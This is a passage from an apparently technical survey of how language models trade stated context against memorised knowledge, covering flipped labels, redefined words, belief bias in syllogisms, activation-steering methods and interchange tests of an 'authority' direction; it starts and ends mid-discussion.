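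If a review is positive, its true label is "POS" and its flipped label is "NEG". The model gives only one of them, so no answer can match both. The rate of matching both would be zero even for a model that applied the reversed rule perfectly, so it is not evidence about what small models can do.

The share of answers that match the flipped label is more informative. After eight examples with flipped labels, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label for 52.6% of the film reviews in one dataset and 51.6% in another. These figures are close to chance, so the model had lost its semantic prior without consistently adopting the new rule.

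The base version of the same model went further. Its accuracy on the first set of reviews changed as follows:

| Flipped examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 66.4 |
| 8 | 37.4 |

With eight correct examples, this model got 91.9% right. By the earlier formula, it applied the reversed rule to about 65% of the reviews. So a model with 8 billion parameters can learn flipped labels at least partly. Its accuracy was still falling steeply at eight examples, a quarter of the number in Wei, Wei and colleagues' prompts.

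Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review. The flipped examples contradict this instruction, so a model that gives the true label is still following part of the prompt.

### Redefined words

A prompt can also state a new meaning directly rather than through examples. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, studied this with a method based on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A typical prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The answer under the new definition is "forest", while "hospital" fits the ordinary meaning. A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word, such as "class".

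Wang calculates how much more strongly the model prefers "forest" in the control prompt:

interference = [log P(forest) − log P(hospital)] in the control − the same difference with "doctor"

In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the difference was 16.6 with neutral words and 8.0 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.6. Even interference this large did not change the answer, because the model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital".

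The average interference was positive in all 11 models, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. In a regression that also accounted for how strongly each model normally preferred the familiar word, interference was lower in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. But a single estimate for size misses a clear difference between base and instruction-tuned models, which is visible in Wang's averages for the two families that he tested at two sizes:

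| | Smaller base | Larger base | Smaller tuned | Larger tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B) | 2.31 | 2.71 | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.56 | 1.31 |

Interference rose with size in both pairs of base models and fell in both pairs of tuned models. The 31-model comparison of fact conflicts found a similar split in Qwen3, where larger base models gave more memorised answers but post-trained models showed almost no trend for capitals. Two families at two sizes are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that size has a different effect before and after post-training.

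Instruction tuning lowered interference in Wang's regression but made PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels. One possible reason is that "In this game, doctor means forest" is an explicit instruction, while a set of mislabelled reviews only implies a rule. Instruction tuning could make a model better at following explicit instructions and more likely to treat the flipped labels as mistakes.

Wang also used activation patching in five of the smaller models, on redefinitions that gave a word its opposite meaning. He copied activations from the control prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning and the later mention of the defined word. This restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference for the new meaning. When he took the activation at the new meaning from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases, even though the patch still lowered the logit of the familiar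 word. So the model has to keep its support for the new meaning as well as suppress the familiar one. But the other item usually had a different new meaning, so recovery may have fallen partly because the patch carried the wrong word.

Some much newer models also make mistakes with redefined terms. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short problems about logic and circuits to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Judging from their percentages, seven of the problems tested a redefinition, and Claude and ChatGPT each got one of these wrong while Gemini got two wrong.

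In one problem, the models had to simplify AB + A′B using a prompt that defined AB as "A or B". Here "+" means "or" and A′ means "not A". Under this definition the expression is always true, because either A or not A must hold. ChatGPT and Gemini answered "B", which is correct only if AB has its usual meaning of "A and B". Claude applied this definition correctly, but rejected another definition that gave a logic gate non-standard behaviour.

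Four mistakes in 21 answers show that the problem still occurs, but not how common it is. Thota and colleagues call it the most frequent type of error, but their percentages for the error types don't add up to 100 for two of the three models. Their comparison also can't show an effect of size, since the models come from different developers that don't publish parameter counts.

### Why the two trends differ

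The amount of evidence is an obvious difference between the two experiments. A prompt in the capitals task contradicts a fact once, while Wei, Wei and colleagues' prompts contained 32 flipped examples. Suppose that larger models have stronger memories but also learn more from each example. In a simple calculation, the prompt wins if the evidence from all the examples exceeds the strength of the memory:

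lead of the prompt's answer = (evidence per example × number of examples) − strength of memory

| | Strength of memory | Evidence per example | Lead after 1 example | Lead after 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 0.02 | −0.98 | −0.36 |
| Large model | 4 | 0.5 | −3.5 | +12 |

With these invented numbers, a single statement is less likely to change the large model's answer than the small one's, but many statements do change it. The results for the three Gemma 3 models that Krishna Kumar tested on film reviews fit this pattern only loosely. One flipped example lowered accuracy by at most 5 points compared with one correct example. With eight examples, accuracy on the two sets of reviews fell by 17 and 24 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, and by 30 and 38 points for the 12-billion-parameter model. But the 4-billion-parameter model lost only 9 and 11 points, less than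 the smallest model.

Stronger memories in larger models should matter more for facts than for labels. Even a small model associates praise with "positive", but it may not know who founded a company. Larger models have learned more such facts, which is one reason they give more memorised answers in fact conflicts. Wang's regression supports a weak link between the strength of an association and its interference. Interference rose by only about 0.11 for each extra unit by which a model normally preferred the familiar word, with both measured in the same log-probability units.

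The tasks also require different abilities. A model can give the in-context answer about a capital by copying it, as the smallest Pythia model apparently did, so a low rate of memorised answers doesn't mean that a small model gives premises more weight than a larger one does. Flipped labels require more than copying, because the model has to recognise that a new review resembles earlier ones and then give it the label those had, as the heads that spread false labels in GPT-J seemed to do.

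This difference in ability explains both trends better than a general preference for memory or for the prompt. Small models can repeat a stated answer but struggle to learn a reversed rule, so they seem to follow the prompt in one experiment and ignore it in the other. Larger models can do both, so whether they follow the prompt depends more on their training and on what the prompt seems to require. Symbol tuning changed how Flan-PaLM handled flipped labels without changing its size, and an instruction to use only the document made five recent models follow false statements almost every time.

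The comparison is still indirect, because none of these studies gave the same models both tests. A direct test would use models of several sizes from one family and give each model the reversed rule in two separate ways, as a one-sentence instruction ("In this task, label praise as negative") and through 32 examples. If a small model followed the instruction but not the examples, it would have trouble learning the rule from examples rather than giving up the labels' ordinary meaning.

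### Does belief bias fall with size?

The explanations lead to different predictions about syllogisms:

| Explanation | Prediction for larger models |
|---|---|
| One stated premise is too little evidence against a stronger memory | More bias, mainly against valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions |
| Larger models know more facts | More bias for obscure topics, little change for familiar ones such as dogs and mammals |
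| Larger models are better at using what the prompt states | Less bias |
| Training determines which source a model follows | No consistent trend with size |

The published measurements fit the last prediction best, though they are too few to rule out the others. When Bertolazzi and colleagues had models answer directly, the content effect for Qwen2.5-32B was at the lower end of the range for the three Qwen2.5 models. But Qwen3-4B, with an eighth as many parameters, had a smaller content effect than any of them. The effect differed more between the two generations of Qwen than between the sizes of Qwen2.5.

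Poddar and colleagues' results also don't show belief bias falling with model size. After subtracting the part of the gap that comes from answering "invalid" too often, the bias is about 4 points for Llama 3.2 3B and about 9 for Llama 3.3 70B. This is not good evidence that the bias grows, because the smaller model rejected about nine in ten arguments, which left little room for believability to change its answers. As with flipped labels, a model's errors can show what it relies on only if it is reasonably good at the task.

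## Can a running model be steered toward the stated premises?

Researchers can push a model toward the information in its prompt without retraining it, by changing its output scores, attention heads or residual stream. When the prompt contradicted a memorised fact, adding a single vector raised the share of answers that followed the prompt by 6 to 19 percentage points in four models. Similar vectors reduce the measured belief bias in syllogisms. But in Qwen2.5-32B, one of them removed most of the content effect and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, because the model gained accuracy where logic and belief conflict and lost nearly as much where they agree.

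### Amplifying the prompt's contribution

Context-aware decoding changes only the model's output. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compare the model's predictions with and without the context, and exaggerate the difference:

new logits = (1 + α) × logits with context − α × logits without context

In the earlier toy model, the logits for London and Warsaw are (2.5, 3.5). Without the false sentence, the context head would have nothing to copy, and the logits would be (0.5, 3.5). If α is 1, the new logits are 2 × (2.5, 3.5) − (0.5, 3.5) = (4.5, 3.5), so London now has the higher logit. This doubles the context head's contribution from 2 to 4 and leaves the memory head's at 3.

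The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals, but the model has to run twice for every word. It raised LLaMA's factuality scores on summaries by 14.3%, and it reportedly works particularly well when the context contradicts what the model has memorised.

None of the studies discussed here tried this on syllogisms, although it would be easy. The premises would be the context, and without them the model could judge the conclusion only by its plausibility. In the earlier example of a valid argument that the model wrongly rejects, logic contributes +0.5 to the score and belief contributes −1, for a total of −0.5. Without the premises, the score would be −1. With an α of 2, the new score is 3 × (−0.5) − 2 × (−1) = +0.5, so the model answers "valid". This works only if the two contributions add up, and if logic contributes something to amplify.

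### Changing attention heads

PH3 is Jin and colleagues' method of finding heads by path patching and setting their output to zero:

new output of a selected head = 0 × original output

The search is expensive, but researchers need to do it only once, and the edited model then runs at its normal speed.

JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", comes from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. It addresses the problem that changing one head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently. The model first runs unchanged while the researchers save the outputs of selected heads. They then add these saved outputs during a second run:

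new output of a selected head = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

The factor β is positive for heads that support the desired answer and negative for heads that work against it.

Researchers can also add a separate steering vector to each selected head. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, scale each vector by how well the head's activations distinguish the desired behaviour from its opposite:

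new output = original output + (head's relevance ÷ highest relevance) × ε × head's steering vector

Here ε sets the overall strength. This method's top 48 heads for truthfulness in Qwen2.5-7B hardly overlapped with the 48 that an established method selected with linear probes. Two methods can therefore steer the same behaviour through largely different heads, so a successful intervention doesn't show that its heads are the only ones involved.

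### Sparse features and a "knob"

Zhao and colleagues, who trained the conflict probes on Llama 3 8B, also developed a steering method called SpARE. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers look for features that are active when the model answers from memory and others that are active when it answers from the context. To steer toward the context, they remove the first group and strengthen the second:

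new stream = stream − active memory features + missing context features

This is more selective than adding one fixed vector, because the edit depends on which features are already present. However, it requires a sparse autoencoder trained for that model.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a single direction that works like a dial. They fine-tuned models on prompts such as "Paris is in England. Where is Paris?", with an instruction to use either the context or prior knowledge. They then searched for a direction *u*, with length 1, that encodes this choice in one layer. Steering sets the stream's value along *u* to a chosen number *c*:

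new stream = stream − (stream · *u*) × *u* + *c* × *u*

This formula sets the stream's component along *u* to *c*, whereas an ordinary steering vector shifts the component from its existing value. For example, if the stream is (3, 1), *u* is (1, 0) and *c* is −2, the new stream is (−2, 1). Minder and colleagues found the direction in fine-tuned models, but it also worked in the original models from the same families.

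### A general direction for fact conflicts?

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, use a simpler recipe. They run each question once by itself and once after a passage with a false answer, and take the difference between the average streams at the last token:

vector = average stream without the passage − average stream with the passage

new stream = stream + α × vector

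A positive α pushes the model toward its memory and a negative one toward the context. The vector is applied at the layer, excluding the final one, where the two averages differ most in direction.

The vector was computed only from questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, including in four paraphrases, but falsely with it. The model had clearly memorised these facts and had also used the passage. The test questions had to meet only the first condition, since Llama 3.1 8B gave the in-context answer to fewer than half of them before any steering.

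The main test used NQ-Swap, a set of questions with name-swapped passages from Longpre and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the in-context answer but not the memorised one.

| Steering toward the context | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| PH3 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 49.1 |
| JuICE | 54.5 | 48.4 | 66.9 | 58.3 |
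| SpARE | 52.7 | 54.4 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| Minder and colleagues | 52.3 | 46.1 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| Lou and colleagues | 55.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 60.2 |

Lou and colleagues ran all these tests themselves rather than using the results published by each method's developers. Their table swaps the citations for PH3, which is Jin and colleagues' method, and JuICE, which came later. The scores are probably still beside the right method names, because the table also wrongly credits CK-PLUG to the SpARE paper, which suggests careless citation rather than mixed-up results.

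The new vector gave the best result for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Lou and colleagues also mark the vector's 55.5% for Llama as the best, but two other methods in the same comparison scored higher (57.2% for CSKS and 56.8% for ContextFocus). As a control, they computed ten vectors from randomly divided prompts. Llama averaged 49.2% with these, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Llama's gain of 6.1 points from the new vector is only about twice that standard deviation, while Qwen3-8B's gain of 19.3 points is almost nine times the standard deviation for that model.

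Stronger evidence in the prompt affected Llama more than steering did. When Lou and colleagues increased the strength of the contextual evidence from 1 to 8 on their scale, the share of in-context answers rose from 49.4% to 73.5% without steering. Steering then added only 1.3 points.

The vector may also partly represent the presence of a usable text rather than a conflict, because it contrasts prompts that have a passage with prompts that have none. Lou and colleagues tested this by computing the same vector with passages that supported the correct answer and with passages unrelated to the question. The three vectors had cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90, so most of the direction seems to reflect the presence of a passage. The conflict does add something, since the vector from conflicting passages steered the model most strongly on all four datasets they tested.

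### Side effects and transfer

Steering toward the context can make a model less accurate when the prompt contains no passage. Without one, steering reduced Llama's accuracy on facts it had memorised from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset.

The vector learned from NQ-Swap worked unevenly on other datasets. It raised in-context answers by 23 points on MemoTrap, where the prompt asks for an unfamiliar ending to a familiar phrase, but by less than one point on CounterFact.

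Some of the apparent transfer may reflect a drop in valid outputs. An appendix, whose percentages differ somewhat from those in the main text, also lists the number of valid outputs. On ParaConflict, steering toward the context raised the in-context share from 81.8% to 98.8%, but valid outputs fell from 1,711 to 1,292. If the percentages refer only to valid outputs, the number of in-context answers fell from about 1,400 to about 1,280. On MemoTrap, where few outputs became invalid, the number of in-context answers rose from about 190 to 330.

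Lou and colleagues then tried the NQ-Swap vectors on harder tasks. On RGB, where the retrieved documents contain deliberate falsehoods, Llama's score for following those documents rose from 62% to 82%. On IFEval, which tests compliance with explicit instructions, it rose only from 33.6% to 35.0%. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of steering. In the appendix, Lou and colleagues attribute the successful examples to a positive α, but in their method they define a positive α as steering toward memory.

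Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had much less success in an earlier study, *That's Deprecated!*, which used a similar difference in means on Llama 3 models. When the context contained false statements about capitals, steering toward it converted 24% of the remaining answers in the 3-billion-parameter model but only 1% in the 8-billion-parameter one. They also steered code generation, using prompts that declared a Python function obsolete or replaced it with another. There, a vector based on factual questions converted only 9% of the larger model's remaining answers to the new information.

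The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Bae and colleagues steered at the layer where their probe was most accurate, and their probes worked best in later layers. Lou and colleagues found that steering in very late layers was weaker or less stable. The layer where a probe best detects a conflict may therefore not be the most effective layer for steering.

### Why steering is conditional in K-CAST

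Valentino and colleagues applied steering directly to judgements of validity. Their vector contrasts the model's correct verdicts with its mistakes:

vector = average stream for correct verdicts − average stream for incorrect verdicts

In Llama 3.2 3B, adding this vector made the model more accurate on invalid arguments, and subtracting it made the model more accurate on valid ones. Adding the vector therefore mostly pushed the model toward answering "invalid", rather than improving its accuracy on both kinds of argument.

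A small example shows why a constant push may not help. Suppose a model answers "valid" when a score is positive. Two valid arguments score +0.8 and −0.5, and two invalid ones score −0.8 and +0.5, so the model gets two of the four right. Lowering every score by 1 makes the model reject all four arguments, so it still gets two right. To get all four right, the push would need to raise the scores of the valid arguments and lower those of the invalid ones.

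Conditional steering chooses the direction separately for each argument. K-CAST compares the current stream with stored streams from 2,400 training arguments and takes a vote among the most similar ones:

new stream = stream − vote × α × vector

The vote is +1 if most of these neighbours are valid and −1 if most are invalid. The minus sign is there because subtracting this vector pushes the model toward "valid". A simpler version, CAST, instead compares the stream with the average valid argument and the average invalid one.

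Valentino and colleagues, who presented the method at AAAI in 2026, report accuracy gains of up to 15 percentage points. The largest gain was in Llama 3.2 3B, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% with CAST and to 92.6% with K-CAST. K-CAST also reduced the measured content effect in that model from 17.5 to 4.0 points. In Qwen2.5-3B, K-CAST reduced the content effect from 7.1 to 5.2 points, but accuracy stayed at 85.3%.

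The vote is already a judgement of validity, based on training arguments with correct labels. K-CAST pushes the model to give that judgement as its answer, so the gain in Llama doesn't show that the model has become better at ignoring memorised knowledge. The accuracy of the vote alone would be a useful comparison. If it is about 93%, the steered model is doing little more than repeating the result of the vote.

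Their content effect also differs from the one Bertolazzi and colleagues use. As in the SemEval measure, half of it is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A constant push toward one answer can reduce this difference without making the model less sensitive to belief.

This makes the results with a fixed α hard to interpret, because Valentino and colleagues ranked them by accuracy divided by content effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised this ratio by 468% but accuracy by only one point. With four examples in the prompt, steering slightly improved Llama 3.1 8B's ratio but lowered its accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%. Accuracy did improve in Llama 3.2 1B, from 58.2% to 73.6%.

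### Less bias, almost as many mistakes

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to remove the influence of plausibility with a vector that contrasts two tasks rather than two answers:

task-difference vector = average stream when judging validity − average stream when judging plausibility

The averages include all the examples in each task, whatever the model answered. Adding the vector is meant to make the model treat the problem more as a question of logic and less as a question of truth. The researchers multiplied the vector by 1.5, which worked best of the five values they tried, and chose the layer by looking at the results.

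In Qwen2.5-32B, answering directly, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. Their accuracy figure is the average of the four combinations of validity and believability, so we can work out what happened to the two kinds of problem:

accuracy when logic and belief agree = accuracy + ½ × CE

accuracy when logic and belief conflict = accuracy − ½ × CE

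| Qwen2.5-32B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Logic and belief agree (%) | 99.0 | 85.8 |
| Logic and belief conflict (%) | 64.2 | 78.6 |

The model gained about 14 points on the problems where belief had misled it and lost about 13 on those where belief had pointed to the right answer. A content effect close to zero therefore doesn't mean the model makes fewer mistakes.

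Some loss is expected, because belief had been helping the model on nearly half of the problems. But the loss is larger than removing belief bias alone would cause. According to the earlier signal detection estimates, Qwen2.5-32B could tell valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well, and mainly used different thresholds for accepting believable and unbelievable conclusions. If the vector had only moved both thresholds to their average, accuracy would have risen to about 90%. So the vector probably also made the model worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or pushed it too far toward one answer.

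The result for Qwen3-14B looks much better, but the ten-point gain in accuracy needs confirmation. Accuracy reportedly rises from 86.54% to 96.70%, and the content effect falls from 0.213 to 0.043. That would be a real improvement in logic, since accuracy on conflict problems would rise by about 19 points with no loss on the others. However, the paper's main results report the same 96.70% accuracy for this model with chain of thought. The appendix lists a different chain-of-thought accuracy, 98.47%, and shows the steered results only as curves. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

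### Comparing the costs

The next table compares the methods with the most evidence about side effects or use on other tasks.

| Method | Cost | Side effects | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuICE | Search for heads, then two runs | Below the unsteered model in 23 of 28 comparisons on complex tasks, in Lou and colleagues' runs | Weak on those tasks |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | Averages from two sets of prompts | 8 to 15% of known facts lost without a passage | Strong on some fact datasets, weak on others |
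| Valentino and colleagues' fixed vector | 2,400 labelled syllogisms | Predictions of ordinary text 2 to 12% worse | Mixed on two other reasoning tasks |
| K-CAST | The same, plus stored streams and a comparison for each prompt | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
| Task-difference vector | Averages from two tasks, plus a search over layers | About 13 points lost where logic and belief agree, in Qwen2.5-32B | Not tested on other tasks |

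The steering vectors raised perplexity on ordinary text by 2% to 3% in Llama 3.2 1B and by 9% to 12% in Gemma 2 9B, depending on the language. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The same vectors raised accuracy on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, by 4 points in Llama and 3 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it by 10 points in Gemma. Valentino and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal, which fits Llama and Qwen better than Gemma.

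### Applying a fact-conflict vector to syllogisms

None of these studies took a steering vector derived from contradicted facts and applied it to syllogisms. Doing so would directly test whether the two problems share a mechanism. Qwen3-8B would be a convenient choice because Lou and colleagues steered it with NQ-Swap and Bertolazzi and colleagues measured its belief bias. When answering directly, it has a content effect of 0.218. It accepts 70% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and rejects 80% of invalid ones with believable conclusions, so it has room to improve on both.

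The experiment would add Lou and colleagues' vector, in the direction of the context, just before the model gives its verdict. The pattern across the four cells would matter more than the overall content effect:

| Result of steering | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model accepts more valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and its other verdicts hardly change | Memory had been displacing false premises |
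| Accuracy improves in both conflict cells and stays high in the others | The vector makes the model rely more on the argument in general |
| The model answers "valid" more often in all four cells | The vector shifts the response threshold |
| Nothing changes, although the vector still works on fact conflicts | The two problems probably depend on different mechanisms |

A positive result would need a further control, using a vector made from irrelevant passages. Lou and colleagues' vector contrasts a question that follows a passage with a question by itself, and the task-difference vector contrasts an argument with a single statement. Both could therefore contain a general signal that the prompt supplies material. If the vector from irrelevant passages reduced belief bias just as much, the effect would have little to do with memory contradicting the premises. Researchers could also run the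 experiment in reverse by adding the task-difference vector to the Poland prompt and checking whether the model answers "London" more often.

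## Do models themselves use the directions that steer them?

Pushing a model along a direction can change its answer even if the model doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs. A stricter test is to swap the values that occur naturally along the direction in two runs and measure how much the answers change. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) did this for the stated authority of a false claim in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*. In three models, the average swap reproduced between 15% and 34% of authority's effect on whether the model followed the prompt. The paper's abstract gives figures twice as large because it adds the effects of two swaps. For belief bias, the closest such experiment seems to be one on mathematics.

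### Readable, steerable and used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

If *x* is 5, the units hold (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

| Hidden unit | Can a probe read *x* from it? | Does changing it change the output? | Does the network use it? |
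|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher could produce any output by steering the second unit, but would learn nothing about how the network copies numbers, because that unit is 0 in every ordinary run.

Language models show similar gaps. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe of a Qwen model's activations ranked hazardous cases above benign ones 98% of the time. But steering with sparse features corrected none of the model's mistakes, and another steering method corrected only 19 of the 79 cases where the model had missed a hazard.

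Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example of the opposite case, a direction that steers a model without matching anything it normally does, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They steered Llama to translate English words into Spanish and Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the natural change at that layer in Llama and 77 times in Qwen. At full length, they had 82% of the effect of copying activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but less than 2% when shortened to the natural length.

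The same researchers also found a direction that a model does use. They trained a model to write down the state of a small puzzle after every move, then altered its internal record of one state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the puzzle's rules, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not simply pushed the model toward one answer.

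### Exchanging natural values

Shih, Winnicki and Cao presented the same false claim with high or low authority, for example "The grass is definitely purple" or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". They then asked for the colour of the grass and compared the logits of 12 colours. Qwen2.5-7B preferred the in-context answer in 90% of high-authority prompts and 14% of low-authority ones.

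The authority direction was the difference in means between high-authority and low-authority prompts, calculated using only claims that agreed with the model's memory. The correct colour was the same in both groups, so the direction should not simply encode a preference for the prompt's answer over the memorised one.

Steering along this direction had a large effect on the share of in-context answers. Adding four times the average difference at one layer raised the share from 14% to 76% in low-authority prompts, and subtracting three times the difference lowered it from 90% to 6% in high-authority prompts.

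The exchange is a gentler intervention. Like Minder and colleagues' method, it sets the stream's value along a direction, but it takes the new value from the matching prompt. If the low-authority stream is (3, 1), the high-authority stream is (5, 4) and the authority direction is (1, 0), the low-authority stream becomes (5, 1). Only its authority value changes, to one that the model itself produced. The researchers repeated this at eight layers, at the last position of the prompt, and did the reverse for the high-authority prompt.

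If *H* and *L* are the shares of in-context answers in high-authority and low-authority prompts, the result is:

gap closure = [(*L* after − *L* before) + (*H* before − *H* after)] ÷ (*H* before − *L* before)

Shih and colleagues give all four quantities, as average probabilities, for a later experiment on what objects are made of. The probability of the in-context answer was 0.600 with high authority and 0.029 with low authority. After the exchange, these became 0.349 and 0.173:

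gap closure = [(0.173 − 0.029) + (0.600 − 0.349)] ÷ (0.600 − 0.029) = 0.395 ÷ 0.571 = 0.69

A gap closure of 0.69 means that the average exchange reproduced about 35% of the effect of authority, not 69%. If each exchange fully reproduced the effect, *L* would rise to 0.600 and *H* would fall to 0.029, and the gap closure would be 2. By the same formula, the steering results for colours give a gap closure of about 1.9.

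### Three models and their controls

The table shows the results for the colour questions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closure (%) | 68 | 56 | 30 |
| 95% confidence interval | 61–75 | 48–64 | 25–37 |
| Average effect reproduced per exchange (%) | 34 | 28 | 15 |

Exchanging values along random directions did almost nothing, but this is an easy control to beat because most random directions capture little of the natural variation between prompts. Shih and colleagues also tried two harder controls: differences between pairs of real activations, and random mixtures of the directions in which activations vary most. They first removed the authority component from both.

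In Qwen, the authority direction had about seven times the effect of the strongest control of either kind. (A table in the paper gives a ratio of 18 for the first kind, but the effects in its appendix, 0.35 and 0.049, give about 7.) Compared with the first kind, it had 2.9 times the effect in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Compared with the second kind, it had only 1.2 times the effect in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal. So there is good evidence that this particular direction matters in Qwen, but only weak evidence that it does in the other two models.

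Exchanging more directions at once increased the effect but made it less specific to authority. On held-out colour facts in Qwen, exchanging one direction reproduced 33% of authority's effect on average, exchanging two reproduced 69%, and exchanging four reproduced 84%. When the researchers rebuilt the directions from shuffled authority labels, two shuffled directions did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 attempts, and four did at least as well as the real four in 66. The extra directions came from prompts with a conflict, so they may partly reflect the model's choice of answer rather than the authority of the claim.

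### Borrowed directions and borrowed values

The questions about materials tested whether the colour direction works elsewhere. On 84 objects, the colour direction closed 9% of the gap, barely more than the strongest control at 4%, while a direction calculated from other material questions closed 57%. On colour questions, the material direction closed 21% of the gap, clearly more than the controls but less than the colour direction's 74%. The two directions therefore have something in common.

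In both tests, the exchanged values came from the task under evaluation. When Shih and colleagues kept the material direction but inserted values from colour prompts, they closed 68% of the gap. This fell to 8% when they deliberately mixed up high and low authority.

However, the values seem to carry little information beyond "high" or "low". Replacing each prompt's value with the average for all colour prompts of the same authority closed 70% of the gap, and using the average from material prompts instead closed 77%. Shih and colleagues chose which comparisons to report from a larger set after seeing the original result, so small differences between them mean little.

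### Readable authority with little effect

Shih and colleagues next used facts about states and countries. A direction derived from one set separated high and low authority in the other almost perfectly. But swapping values along this direction at any single layer had an effect of at most 0.04, compared with an authority gap of 0.45 for countries and 0.49 for states.

They conclude that a model can represent authority without using that representation to choose its answer. But unlike the successful test, this one used a borrowed direction and only one layer at a time. The second difference matters. When Shih, Winnicki and Darve replaced the entire stream at one layer and position with the stream from a correct prompt, the effect was also less than 2% of what they got by replacing it at every remaining layer. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a direction.

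Changing the prompt provides better evidence. When the researchers added redundant sentences, such as statements identifying each place with itself, the authority gap fell from 0.45 to 0.12 for countries and from 0.49 to 0.07 for states, but about 90% of the readable authority signal remained. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. How much the signal influences the answer can evidently depend on text unrelated to authority.

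How a prompt expresses authority also matters. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed Qwen's answers by only about one percentage point. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise reports that models agree with users' mistaken opinions whatever expertise the users claim. However, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports that three models followed wrong hints about medical questions more often when the hints came from someone with more authority.

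### Comparison with a direction that transfers

These results seem to contradict those of Lou and colleagues, whose steering vector worked on several datasets of contradicted facts. It also transferred between six kinds of fact within CounterFact, including religion, occupation and sport.

Different measures could explain much of the disagreement. Lou and colleagues add their vector at a strength they tune on separate questions, whereas an exchange can only use values that occur naturally. A direction could steer many tasks while varying little in ordinary runs, like the second unit in the tiny network. The two vectors also represent different contrasts. One separates questions with a passage from questions without one, and the other separates a firm claim from a rumour.

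But Shih and colleagues don't report what happens when they steer material questions with the colour direction, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the measure. They did find that, on colour questions, steering transferred between several expressions of authority, such as cited evidence and expert sources. Lou and colleagues call their direction "a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism".

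Two experiments would help. One would add the colour direction to material prompts at several strengths. The other would swap the natural values along Lou and colleagues' vector between a question with a passage and the same question without it.

### Can an exchange mislead?

Makelov and colleagues built their tiny network to show that exchanges can also go wrong. Suppose *x* is 1 in one run, so the units hold (1, 0, 1), and 5 in the other. Exchanging values along the direction halfway between the first and second units changes the first run's units to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the network used this direction, although it normally uses neither unit. The exchange carries part of the difference in the first unit over to the second, which changes the output.

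They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Exchanging activations along one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but exchanging all of the layer's activations did not reduce it at all.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see such cases as a normal result of how networks spread information over many units. They show that Makelov and colleagues' check for illusions would also reject the third unit, even though the tiny network uses it. They also note that the exchange in GPT-2 changed the predicted name only 4% of the time.

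The authority experiment is less exposed to this problem because Shih and colleagues made their exchanges in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues argue that exchanges are less likely to mislead. Using a difference in means also helps, because the second unit is 0 in every run and so can't contribute to a difference between averages.

By the later layers, the value along the authority direction may partly reflect the answer the model has already chosen. If so, exchanging that value would transfer the decision rather than its cause.

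### The same test for plausibility

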